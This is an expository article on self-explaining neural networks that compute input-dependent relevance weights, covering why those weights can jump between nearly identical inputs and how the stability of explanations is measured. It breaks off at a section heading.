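# Input-dependent relevance weights in neural networks and the stability of their explanations

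## Models that compute new weights for every input

Some neural networks compute a separate set of relevance weights, θ(x), for each input x. They multiply each weight by one feature of the input and add up the products to get a prediction. Because the prediction is exactly this sum, the weights also serve as a local explanation, which explains one prediction rather than the whole model. The best-known design of this kind is the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built up in stages from linear regression in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018).

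The weights in such models can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs, even when the prediction does not change. Suppose a bank tells a customer that their debts counted most against them, but would have named their short time in the job if their income had been one dollar higher. The bank has explained little, even if the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

### From fixed coefficients to computed ones

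Linear regression predicts with the formula

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

where x₁ to xₙ are the features of one case, θ₁ to θₙ are coefficients that training fixes once for all cases, and θ₀ is a constant offset. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trace its readability to three properties. The features are things somebody measured, so a reader knows what x₂ is. Each coefficient has a sign and a size, which give the direction and strength of that feature's effect. And the terms enter a plain sum, so the effect of one feature does not get mixed up with the effect of another. Length matters too: Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, pass on a warning from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that a linear model with a great many features is no easier to grasp than a compact neural network.

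The price of fixed coefficients is rigidity, because a missed payment has to count the same for a student and for a pensioner. The first step towards SENN removes that restriction by making the coefficients a function of the input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx

The raised T means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the formula omits the offset for simplicity. A neural network computes the weights θ(x), and ordinary regression is the special case in which the network returns the same weights for every x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their network on a dataset of criminal defendants labelled with COMPAS scores, a private company's ratings of the risk of reoffending. Its accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, which classifies using fixed coefficients.

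The new formula alone does not make the model interpretable. For any function f, we can define θ(x) as f(x) times x, divided by the squared length of x, and θ(x)ᵀx then equals f(x) at every input except zero. Any black box therefore fits the form, and products that add up to the prediction are no evidence that the weights mean anything. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. They want it to behave like linear regression near each input, which requires that close inputs get similar weights.

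### One prediction, worked through

Suppose a credit model scores an applicant's risk of default, with higher scores meaning more risk. For one applicant, the network computes the weights below (all numbers are invented).

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Debt as a share of yearly income | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
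| Score | | | 2.5 |

A contribution is the product of a weight and its feature, and the model computes its prediction from the contributions. The two columns rank the features differently because debt has the largest weight but missed payments contribute most to the score. Weights also depend on units. If the bank records debt as 50 percent instead of 0.5, a weight of 0.03 gives the same contribution of 1.5 that a weight of 3.0 gave before. Contributions depend on which value of a feature is recorded as zero, so an applicant with no missed payments gets a contribution of zero from that feature whatever its weight.

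Papers differ on what they count as the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define it as the set of pairs of concept value and weight, and they call the weights "influence scores", but Marcinkevičs and Vogt use that term for the product of the concept value and the weight. Anyone comparing explanations from two papers has to check first which quantities each paper reports.

In linear regression, the weight of 0.9 would also mean that one more missed payment adds 0.9 to the score. Here that holds only if the weights don't change. Suppose that for the same applicant with three missed payments, the network computes the weights −0.2, 2.0 and 1.0. The contributions become −0.8, 1.0 and 3.0, and the score is 3.2, so the extra missed payment has added 0.7 instead of 0.9. With larger changes in the weights, the score could even have fallen. A coefficient is usually read as the effect of a small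 change in its feature, but that reading depends on θ(x) being stable around the input.

Making "stable" precise takes a few terms from calculus and linear algebra.

- The norm of a list of numbers, ‖v‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the first applicant's weights it is √(0.04 + 9 + 0.81), about 3.14.
- The gradient of a function with one output, ∇f(x), lists its slopes at x, one for each feature. In linear regression the gradient is the list of coefficients, the same everywhere.
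- The Jacobian does this for a function with several outputs. It is a table with one row per output, and each row is that output's gradient.
- The Hessian is the table of second derivatives. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves, which is what "curvature" means, and for linear regression it is zero.
- A Lipschitz constant of a function F is a number L such that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ is never more than L times ‖x − y‖. It caps how fast the output can change. A local Lipschitz constant does the same only for inputs near a given point.

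### The three parts of a self-explaining network

Raw features suit a credit model with a dozen meaningful columns. They suit images badly, since nobody recognises an object by the brightness of pixel 412. SENN's second step therefore replaces the raw inputs by concepts, h(x), a small number of higher-level quantities computed from the input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) is a single number that gives the degree to which concept i is present. Setting h(x) = x recovers the earlier form.

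The concept encoder, the part of the network that computes h(x), need not be learned. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list sums over chosen groups of inputs, feature extractors hand-designed by experts, and distances to a few stored example cases. When no such knowledge is available, the encoder can learn the concepts along with the rest of the network, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for them. The concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input, so a second network tries to reconstruct the input from them and training penalises its errors. They should overlap little, which a sparsity penalty encourages. They should also be understandable to people, so the researchers show, for each concept, the few training examples on which it takes its highest values. On handwritten digits, one learned concept responded to diagonal strokes like those in sevens, and another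 to stylised twos. A person therefore has to guess what a learned concept represents from these examples, and a wrong guess makes the explanation misleading even if every weight is right.

The parametrizer computes the weights θ(x) from the raw input, not from the concepts. By design, it has most of the model's capacity, while the concept encoder stays simple. For the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the encoder has two convolutional layers (the standard building block for images), while the parametrizer has five wider ones followed by further layers. Because the parametrizer is the more complex part, irregular behaviour is most likely to appear in the weights. In classification, the parametrizer produces one weight per concept and class. With ten digit classes, each concept has ten weights, and the explanation usually shows only the one for the predicted class.

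The aggregator combines the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) into the output. In all the experiments of the 2018 paper it is a plain sum.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for the model's explanations. The first is explicitness, which means that a person can understand an explanation immediately. They judge this by inspection, and it depends mostly on the concepts. The second is faithfulness, which means that the scores reflect what drives the model's output. The additive form helps in testing this, because setting a weight to zero removes exactly one concept from the sum. In an ordinary image network, "removing" a pixel means painting it black or grey, and the new colour may not be neutral. The third is stability, which means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. The architecture does not ensure this, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty, the robustness loss,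 that pushes the model to behave near each input as though its weights were constant.

### The formal definition

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call f a self-explaining prediction model if it has the form

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

and meets five conditions:

1. The aggregator g is monotone and additively separable, meaning that it splits into a sum of terms with one product in each.
2. Raising any one of the products never lowers the output.
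3. θ is locally difference-bounded by h.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. The number of concepts k is small.

A plain sum satisfies the first two, and so does a weighted sum with positive weights. The last two are matters of judgement that depend on the application. The third condition carries the idea of stability. It says that around every input x₀ there is some distance δ > 0 and some number L such that, for all x closer to x₀ than δ,

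‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

This resembles a local Lipschitz condition, except that it measures the change in the weights against the change in the concepts, because the model is supposed to be linear in its concepts. Both δ and L may depend on x₀. The paper describes a single bound for the whole input space as too restrictive, because real data tend to lie on thin, irregularly shaped regions.

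How strict the condition is depends heavily on the choice of concepts. When the concepts are the raw inputs, it rules out almost nothing, because networks made of standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region and the definition sets no upper limit on L. A credit model whose weights change drastically when income changes by one dollar can satisfy the definition with L in the millions. Membership in the class is therefore no evidence that such a model is stable, and judging its stability requires knowing how large L is near the inputs of interest.

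When the encoder compresses the input, the same condition becomes very strict, because if two neighbouring inputs have identical concept values, the right-hand side is zero and their weights must also be identical. An MNIST digit image has 784 pixels. With five concepts, there are at least 779 independent directions in which a small change to the image leaves every concept value unchanged, to a first approximation, and the condition requires the weights to stay constant along all of them. The parametrizer receives all 784 pixels, and nothing in its construction prevents it from responding to those changes. The robustness loss discourages such responses during training but does not rule them out.

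### Related designs and the post-hoc alternative

Statisticians had the basic idea decades before SENN. In 1993 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed varying-coefficient models, in which the outcome is linear in some variables while the coefficients depend smoothly on others, called effect modifiers. For example, the effect of a drug dose might vary with age. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe SENN as a relative of this model in which the features act as their own effect modifiers. The coefficients need some constraint to keep them stable, because a single observation cannot determine a whole set of its own. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call the problem ill-posed unless the modeller adds structure such as smoothness or sparsity. Classical methods often supply this structure by estimating the coefficients at each point with a regression on the surrounding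 data that weights nearby cases more heavily. Neighbouring points then share most of their data, so their coefficients are similar. A neural network that maps x directly to θ(x) does no such local fitting.

Contextual explanation networks separate the two roles that x plays in SENN. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) classified households as poor or not poor. Their network turned a satellite image of the area into the weights of a linear model, which they then applied to answers from a household survey. The network learned to produce different linear models for urban and rural areas. They warned that an unrestricted network might generate unstable, overfitted local models.

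Dynamic linear networks, of which B-cos networks are the main current example, design every layer so that the network's output equals the input multiplied by a single matrix that depends on that input. This decomposition is exact, but exactness again does not distinguish them from other networks. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) point out in *B-cos GNNs* that networks with the common ReLU activation can be rewritten in a similar way, but that the resulting weights do not generally have the alignment with input patterns that B-cos training produces.

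Attention, a mechanism central to modern language models, also computes new weights for each input. The weights are usually positive and sum to one, and the model uses them to average internal representations of the words. Those representations already mix information from the surrounding text, so it is unclear whether a weight on a word's position is a weight on the word itself. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that they could often construct a completely different set of weights that left the prediction effectively unchanged. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that this does not disprove the usefulness of attention as explanation in general, and they offered four tests for deciding when it can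 be used as one.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe SENN, dynamic linear networks and attention with one formula, a sum of features multiplied by input-dependent coefficients. They distinguish the models by the constraint each places on the coefficients. SENN requires the coefficients to match the model's gradient. They also note that several later models follow the SENN framework without keeping this constraint, so a model labeled "self-explaining" was not necessarily trained for stability.

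The alternative to these designs is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for an already trained model. The simplest method reports the gradient of the output with respect to the input. LIME perturbs the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving the most weight to the perturbations most similar to the original input. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to each possible subset of the others. These methods work on existing models, which is a large practical advantage, but as Al-Shedivat and colleagues stress, the model never bases its prediction on their scores. The scores also depend on choices that users seldom see, such as what value replaces an "absent" feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank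 correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Built-in weights avoid this disagreement because the model uses them to make the prediction, but they still describe the model only at a single input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, proved that if all one knows about a model is that it is differentiable, its gradient at one point does not reduce the complexity of the set of functions it might be. The gradient becomes informative if the model is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. Their theorems concern post-hoc methods, but much of the reasoning applies to built-in weights too. Knowing θ(x) at one input gives the exact arithmetic of that prediction, but not the weights the network would compute for an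 input that differs in the third decimal place.

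## Why the weights can jump when the prediction does not

Weights can change sharply between neighbouring inputs for three reasons. Training may leave them undetermined, because many sets of weights give the same prediction. The model may be curved, so that its slope differs between the two inputs. Or it may have kinks, where the slope switches abruptly from one value to another. A modeller can fix undetermined weights without changing any prediction, but removing curvature or kinks would change the function itself.

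### Many weights, one prediction

The training error depends on the weights only through the sum θ(x)ᵀx. Any two weight functions with the same sum are equally good as far as training is concerned, even if one of them is useless as an explanation. Here is an extreme case with two features:

θ(x) = (1, 1) + 2 sin(100(x₁ − 1)) · (−x₂, x₁)

Multiplying the second part by x gives −x₂x₁ + x₁x₂, which is zero for any value of the sine, so the model always predicts x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1), the sine is zero and the weights are (1, 1). At (1.0157, 1), the sine is almost exactly 1 and the weights are about (−1, 3.03). The prediction rises only from 2 to 2.0157, but the first feature, which had the same weight as the second, now counts against the outcome. The weights changed about 180 times as much as the input did. Replacing the 100 in the formula with a million would make that ratio about ten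 thousand times larger without changing any prediction.

In any model of this form, adding a vector perpendicular to x to the weights doesn't change the prediction. With n features, there are n − 1 independent directions for that vector at every input. If the model uses learned concepts, the vector has to be perpendicular to h(x) instead. The weights of a classifier are even less constrained, because class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. A digit classifier with five concepts and ten classes computes 50 weights for each image, but the probabilities determine only nine combinations of them.

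The training error doesn't favour the sine solution either, so the example proves only that bad solutions exist. There is mixed evidence on whether real training produces them.

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, discuss the problem for a network for tabular data that uses the same formula plus a constant offset. They point out that one feature's term can turn into another feature altogether. If the network learns the weight x₂/x₁ for the first feature, that feature's contribution is x₂. They therefore advise some care in reading the weights, but none of their tests showed the problem, and they suspect that the form of the model steers training towards sensible solutions. (This particular bad solution would be hard to learn anyway, since the weight grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero.)

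Their main test used 100,000 simulated training cases with eight features and the true function

½x₁ − ¼x₂² + ½|x₃| sin(2x₃) + ½x₄x₅ + ⅛x₅²x₆

The features x₇ and x₈ have no effect, although x₈ is correlated with x₂. On new data the fitted model had a mean squared error of 1.0047, compared with 0.9955 for the true function. The weights also looked right, with those of x₁ staying close to ½ and those of x₇ and x₈ varying only slightly around zero.

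More than one set of weights can be right, though. The term ½x₄x₅ could belong to x₄ with a weight of ½x₅, to x₅ with a weight of ½x₄, or to both in any proportion, and no amount of data can distinguish these choices. Even a term with a single feature can be misread. The natural weight for −¼x₂² is −¼x₂, but its slope is −½x₂, so anyone who reads the weight as the effect of a small change will underestimate the effect by half.

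Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, did run into the problem. They studied a design for tabular data in which the network computes the offset afresh for each input along with the weights. In a simulation with 2,000 training cases and the true function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, they trained two versions, one built on a plain network and one on a more complex residual network. For one test case they compared the weights with the true slopes:

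| | Truth | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.888 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.488 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.702 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0444 |

The plain network predicts almost as well as the noise in the data allows, yet judging by its explanation, neither feature matters. The residual network gives a better explanation even though its predictions are worse, so we can't use a network's accuracy to judge how good its weights are.

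Hammer and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the L1 penalty in the original design, which is based on the sum of the absolute weights and should encourage short explanations. Their example is the function x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (2, 4), where weights of 7 and 0 give the same prediction, 14, as the true weights of 1 and 3. The example is slightly off, because the penalty is 7 for the false weights and only 4 for the true ones. But weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14, with a penalty of just 3.5. For a given prediction, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value, counting the offset as a feature whose value is always 1. In the test case from the table, both features were smaller than 1 in absolute value, so putting everything in the offset gave the smallest penalty. A model that minimised this penalty exactly would also be unstable,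 giving all the weight to the first feature at (4.01, 4) and all of it to the second at (4, 4.01).

Two design choices may explain why LocalGLMnet avoided this problem. Its offset is the same constant for all cases, so it cannot account for the individual predictions, and Richman and Wüthrich trained it without an L1 penalty. The task matters too. In a benchmark of simulated data, Hammer and colleagues measured the error in using the weights to predict the model's response to small changes in the input. On a linear function, the average error over ten training runs was 0.02, compared with 5.98 for random scores. On a function with sudden steps, it was 3.95, compared with 8.81 for random scores, although steps make slopes hard for any method to match.

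Requiring the weights to equal the model's gradient leaves only one possible set of weights at each input, since a differentiable function has only one gradient there, but the data may not determine that gradient. Suppose every applicant's file lists both a monthly salary and a yearly salary twelve times as large. A model can use either figure, or a mixture of the two, and make the same predictions for every real applicant. More generally, a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the input space, a function with given values on that surface can have any slopes in the directions perpendicular to it. Two models can therefore agree on every realistic input and still have very different gradients.

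### Functions that bend

Suppose the weights do equal the gradient. They must still change wherever the slope changes. Take

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

The ripple never shifts the prediction by more than 0.01, but its slope is cos(100x₂), which falls from 1 at x₂ = 0 to −1 at x₂ = 0.0314. A slight increase in x₂ raises the prediction at the first input and lowers it at the second. Both slopes are accurate, but each describes the model only over a distance of about 0.01 in x₂.

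The prediction can barely change even when the gradient changes much more. After a small step δ, the gradient has changed by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, and the prediction by about ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. If the step is perpendicular to the gradient, the first term in the prediction's change is zero. If this step has length ε and the curvature in its direction is c, the gradient changes by at least cε, but the prediction only by cε²/2. With c = 100 and ε = 0.01, the gradient changes by at least 1 and the prediction by 0.005. Making the step ten times shorter cuts the change in the gradient by a factor of ten and the change in the prediction by a factor of a hundred.

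Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) gave an early demonstration on real images in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a pre-trained network, classified correctly, and searched for the changes to each photograph that would most disturb its explanation. No pixel value could move by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the predicted label had to stay the same. They computed the explanations with the plain gradient and two related post-hoc methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the photograph. DeepLIFT passes scores back through the network according to how each unit's activity differs from its activity on the reference image.

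The search took 300 small steps per image. Depending on the version, it lowered the scores of the most important pixels, moved the centre of the importance map, or concentrated importance in a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the importance to a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb, though the search could still change its results.

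Random noise also changed which pixels ranked as most important. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But a thousand pixels are only about 2% of a typical ImageNet input, so small shifts in the scores can reshuffle the list, and the researchers note that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate changes disrupted the explanations far more than random noise did.

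Ghorbani and colleagues trace part of the fragility to the number of inputs. In a model of the form g(wᵀx), moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes wᵀx by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1, that sum can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, or nearly 390 for an image made up of 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one. But this model does not fully explain their results. Its gradient always points along w, so only the gradient's length can change. Because they rescale each image's scores to sum to one, the explanation they measure would stay the same. Changing how the pixels rank by relevance requires a network with several units that respond to different directions.

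In the toy model, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most. This is not always true of deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right angles, so a change to the image can alter the explanation and keep the label. They do not attribute this to a fault in the explanation methods. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image, but the network's sensitivity changes between them.

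Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made explanations match a target of their choice. For each of six post-hoc methods, they drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair until its explanation resembled the other's, while penalizing any change in the network's output. A picture of a dog got the explanation of a cat picture, and another image got an explanation map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The network, VGG-16, classified every altered image as it had the original, and the median change in its output vector was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

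Their account of the cause is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. A hiker who follows a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the line bends, and at a sharp bend it can turn a long way within a few steps. Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for smooth networks. If p and p₀ are two inputs on the same surface and n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then, as long as the gradient does not come too close to zero,

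‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby and d is the distance between the two inputs along the surface.

For example, let f(x) be the distance of x from the origin. The inputs with output 0.01 then form a circle of radius 0.01, whose curvature is 1/0.01 = 100. Moving halfway round the circle covers a distance of 0.0314 and reverses the gradient, a change of 2, while the output stays at exactly 0.01. The bound allows a change of up to 3.14. The two inputs are only 0.02 apart in a straight line. On a more crumpled surface, the path between two inputs can exceed the straight-line distance by much more, so inputs that look identical can have unrelated gradients. High curvature permits large changes in the gradient but does not guarantee them. Smoothing the network is a possible remedy because low curvature rules such changes out.

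Both experiments used ordinary classifiers and post-hoc explanations. Their results apply to built-in weights to the extent that the weights track the gradient, which SENN's robustness loss encourages. Matching weights to the gradient determines which weights are correct, but on a strongly curved function the correct weights are unstable. The problem persists in newer architectures. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still name irregular input gradients as the root cause and trace them to training objectives that do not restrict how the gradient varies with the input.

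### Kinks

Many networks are not smooth. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs on unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. As *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes, a network of such units divides the input space into regions with flat sides. Inside each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant, but the gradient can jump at the border, where some unit switches on or off.

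*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates this with the function max(x₁, x₂), which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. At (1.001, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (1, 1.001) it is (0, 1). The prediction is 1.001 at both points, but all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. The jump is the same size however close together the two points are.

The all-purpose formula from the previous section, f(x)x/‖x‖², gives this function stable weights of about 0.5 and 0.5 at both inputs. But these weights do not describe how a small change would affect the output, since slightly increasing x₂ at (1.001, 1) has no effect. Near a kink, weights cannot be both stable and equal to the slope.

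Kinks affect built-in weights less severely than they affect post-hoc gradients. If the parametrizer is itself a ReLU network, its outputs θ(x) are continuous, so the weights cannot jump, but their rate of change can. With raw inputs as concepts, each weight is a linear function of x inside a region, and the prediction, being a sum of weights times features, is quadratic there, with kinks between regions. If training pushes the weights to match a gradient that jumps, they have to change steeply near the jump, and a user who compares two inputs on either side cannot tell this steep change from a jump.

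A kink is an extreme case of curvature. Softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU, is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), where z is the unit's input and β sets the sharpness of the bend. Its second derivative peaks at β/4, so the curvature grows without limit as β increases and the curve approaches a ReLU. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so a search for harmful changes has no gradient to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a softplus copy, then tested the altered images on the original network, where they also worked.

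Depth seems to make these jumps worse. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), the gradients of standard ReLU networks look more like white noise as layers are added, so the gradient at one input becomes a poorer guide to the gradient at a nearby one. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three competing hypotheses for noisy gradient maps: that the scattered pixels are crucial to the network's decision, that the noise is meaningless local variation caused by kinks, and that important features have small gradients because the network's response to them has levelled off. A steadier map would hide something true about the network if the first hypothesis is right, but not if the second is.

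### Noise on handwritten digits

To motivate SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little random noise to an MNIST digit and ran the result through a conventional image network. The predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. This is a single image, and the change in explanations may have several causes. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, 100 per explanation in the paper's experiments, so the scores can vary somewhat even when the image stays the same.

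The tiny change in probability is also weaker evidence of an unchanged prediction than it seems, because probabilities near 1 barely change as the score rises. With two classes, a score of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and a score of 12 gives 0.99999, so the score can rise by a fifth while the probability rises by only 0.00004. Many explanations, including SENN's weights, explain the score rather than the probability, so part of a change in the explanation may reflect a real change in the score that barely shows in the probability.

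Building the weights into the model did not by itself make the explanations stable. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained SENN without the robustness loss and gave it slightly altered copies of one digit, its explanations varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other. With the loss at a strength of 0.0002, they were steadier. This comparison does not show whether undetermined weights or curvature caused the instability, because the loss discourages both.

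Their COMPAS example, which is closer to a decision about people, compares two defendants whose records were identical except for the variable that marks a person as African American. The explanations for the two were more consistent when the model was trained with the penalty. Differing weights are less clearly a fault here. Changing the variable from 0 to 1 is not a small step, and if a model treats prior offences differently depending on race, its explanations should show that.

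### Telling the causes apart

Suppose two neighbouring inputs, x and x′, have clearly different explanations. We should first compare their scores, because a large difference in score may justify the difference in explanation.

If the explanation consists of contributions, the next step is to find out whether the weights or the features changed. The change in a contribution is the sum of three terms, which are the old weight times the change in the feature, the old feature value times the change in the weight, and the product of the two changes. (Myana and colleagues make a similar split for a post-hoc method.) For the credit applicant in the previous section, a third missed payment raised the contribution of missed payments from 1.8 to 3.0. Of that 1.2, the extra payment accounts for 0.9, the change in the weight for 0.2, and the product for 0.1. The contribution of debt fell from 1.5 to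 1.0 although the debt was the same, so the change in its weight accounts for the whole drop. When the features are learned concepts, the change can come almost entirely from the features. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that the concepts h(x) can change greatly while the weights θ(x) stay much the same.

If the weights did change, comparing them with the model's true gradient shows why. Standard software computes this gradient automatically. The comparison is direct when the concepts are the raw inputs, but learned concepts also require the Jacobian of the concept encoder.

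| Cause | Gradient at x and x′ | After halving the distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined weights | Nearly the same, although the weights differ | Still nearly the same |
| Curvature | Different | The difference shrinks by about half |
| Kink | Different | The difference keeps its size while the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the kink, then drops sharply |

The causes can occur together. If the gradient changes and the weights also differ from it, the model is curved or kinked and its weights are undetermined. Comparing the weights with the gradient at one input is never enough. In the sine example, the weights equal the gradient at (1, 1) and differ from it only at the inputs around that point.

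Retraining from a different random start can also reveal undetermined weights. If two runs make the same predictions with different weights, the data did not determine the weights. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the data determined them, because an L1 penalty can push every run towards the same misleading solution. To judge how much variation is noise, Richman and Wüthrich suggest adding a feature of pure random numbers, on the same scale as the others, and checking how far its weights stray from zero. In their simulation, the irrelevant feature x₇ served this purpose. Its weights had a standard deviation of 0.046, and at the strict significance level they chose, weights within about 0.15 of zero were no evidence that a feature mattered.

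The halving test needs the gradient rather than the built-in weights, because a ReLU parametrizer's weights change continuously even where the gradient jumps. Computing the Hessian at x can't replace the test, since in an ordinary ReLU network the Hessian is zero at almost every input, even right beside a kink.

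## Measuring how stable an explanation is

To measure an explanation's stability, we change the input slightly, compute the explanation again and measure how much it changes. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the many formulas for this and found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It defines an explanation as a set of important features, which is stable if adding a few more features to the set rarely changes the prediction, so its test doesn't compare two neighbouring inputs.

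Measuring stability in the sense used here takes five steps:

1. Choose what to compare: the weights, the contributions or a post-hoc method's scores, always for the same output and the same class.
2. Choose how to measure distance, both between two explanations and between two inputs.
3. Choose the neighbourhood, meaning which inputs count as close.
4. Choose how to search it, by random sampling or by looking for the worst case.
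5. Choose the summary: the largest or the average change around each input, and then a median or percentile across inputs.

Each choice can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

The oldest formal measure is the local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, a workshop paper, proposed for post-hoc explanations. If e(x) is the list of scores for input x, the estimate is

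L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x. They set ε to 0.1. For SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace e(x) by the weights θ(x) and divide by the change in the concepts, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, as in the third condition of their formal definition.

In the sine example from the previous section, the weights change sharply while the prediction stays x₁ + x₂. Between (1, 1) and (1.0157, 1), the weights change by 2.85 over a distance of 0.0157, so the ratio is about 182. Other neighbours give larger ratios, and moving x₁ by only 0.001 gives about 283, which is close to the maximum. A linear model's weights never change, so its ratio is zero.

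Continuous changes make little sense for data such as COMPAS, where most variables are categories. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a sample-based version, in which x′ must be another example from the dataset. This version needs no search, since a computer can check every pair, but it is a weaker test because it misses any instability that doesn't appear in any pair in the data. The choice of ε also needs care, because two people who differ in one variable coded as 0 or 1 are at least 1 apart. With ε = 0.1, the test only compares people who match on every such variable.

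### Largest and average change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

If the Lipschitz ratio never exceeds L in this neighbourhood, max-sensitivity is at most L times r. This bound can be very loose. In the sine example with r = 0.1, the bound is 28, while the largest actual change is about 3.0. Replacing the 100 inside the sine with a million raises the Lipschitz ratio to about 2.8 million, but max-sensitivity stays at about 3.0 because the weights swing between the same extremes, only faster. The ratio measures how quickly an explanation can change. Checking whether a neighbouring applicant could have received a very different explanation requires max-sensitivity, which measures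 the size of the change.

Average sensitivity uses the mean over random neighbours instead of the maximum. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) define it in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* as the average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x‖. In the sine example, moving from (1, 1) to a random point within 0.1 changes the weights by 1.8 on average, and dividing by ‖x‖ = 1.41 gives 1.3. The average describes how ordinary noise affects an explanation, while the maximum also covers rare bad cases and deliberate attacks.

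An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect score on all these measures, as Yeh and colleagues point out. A stability score therefore means little without a separate test of faithfulness.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

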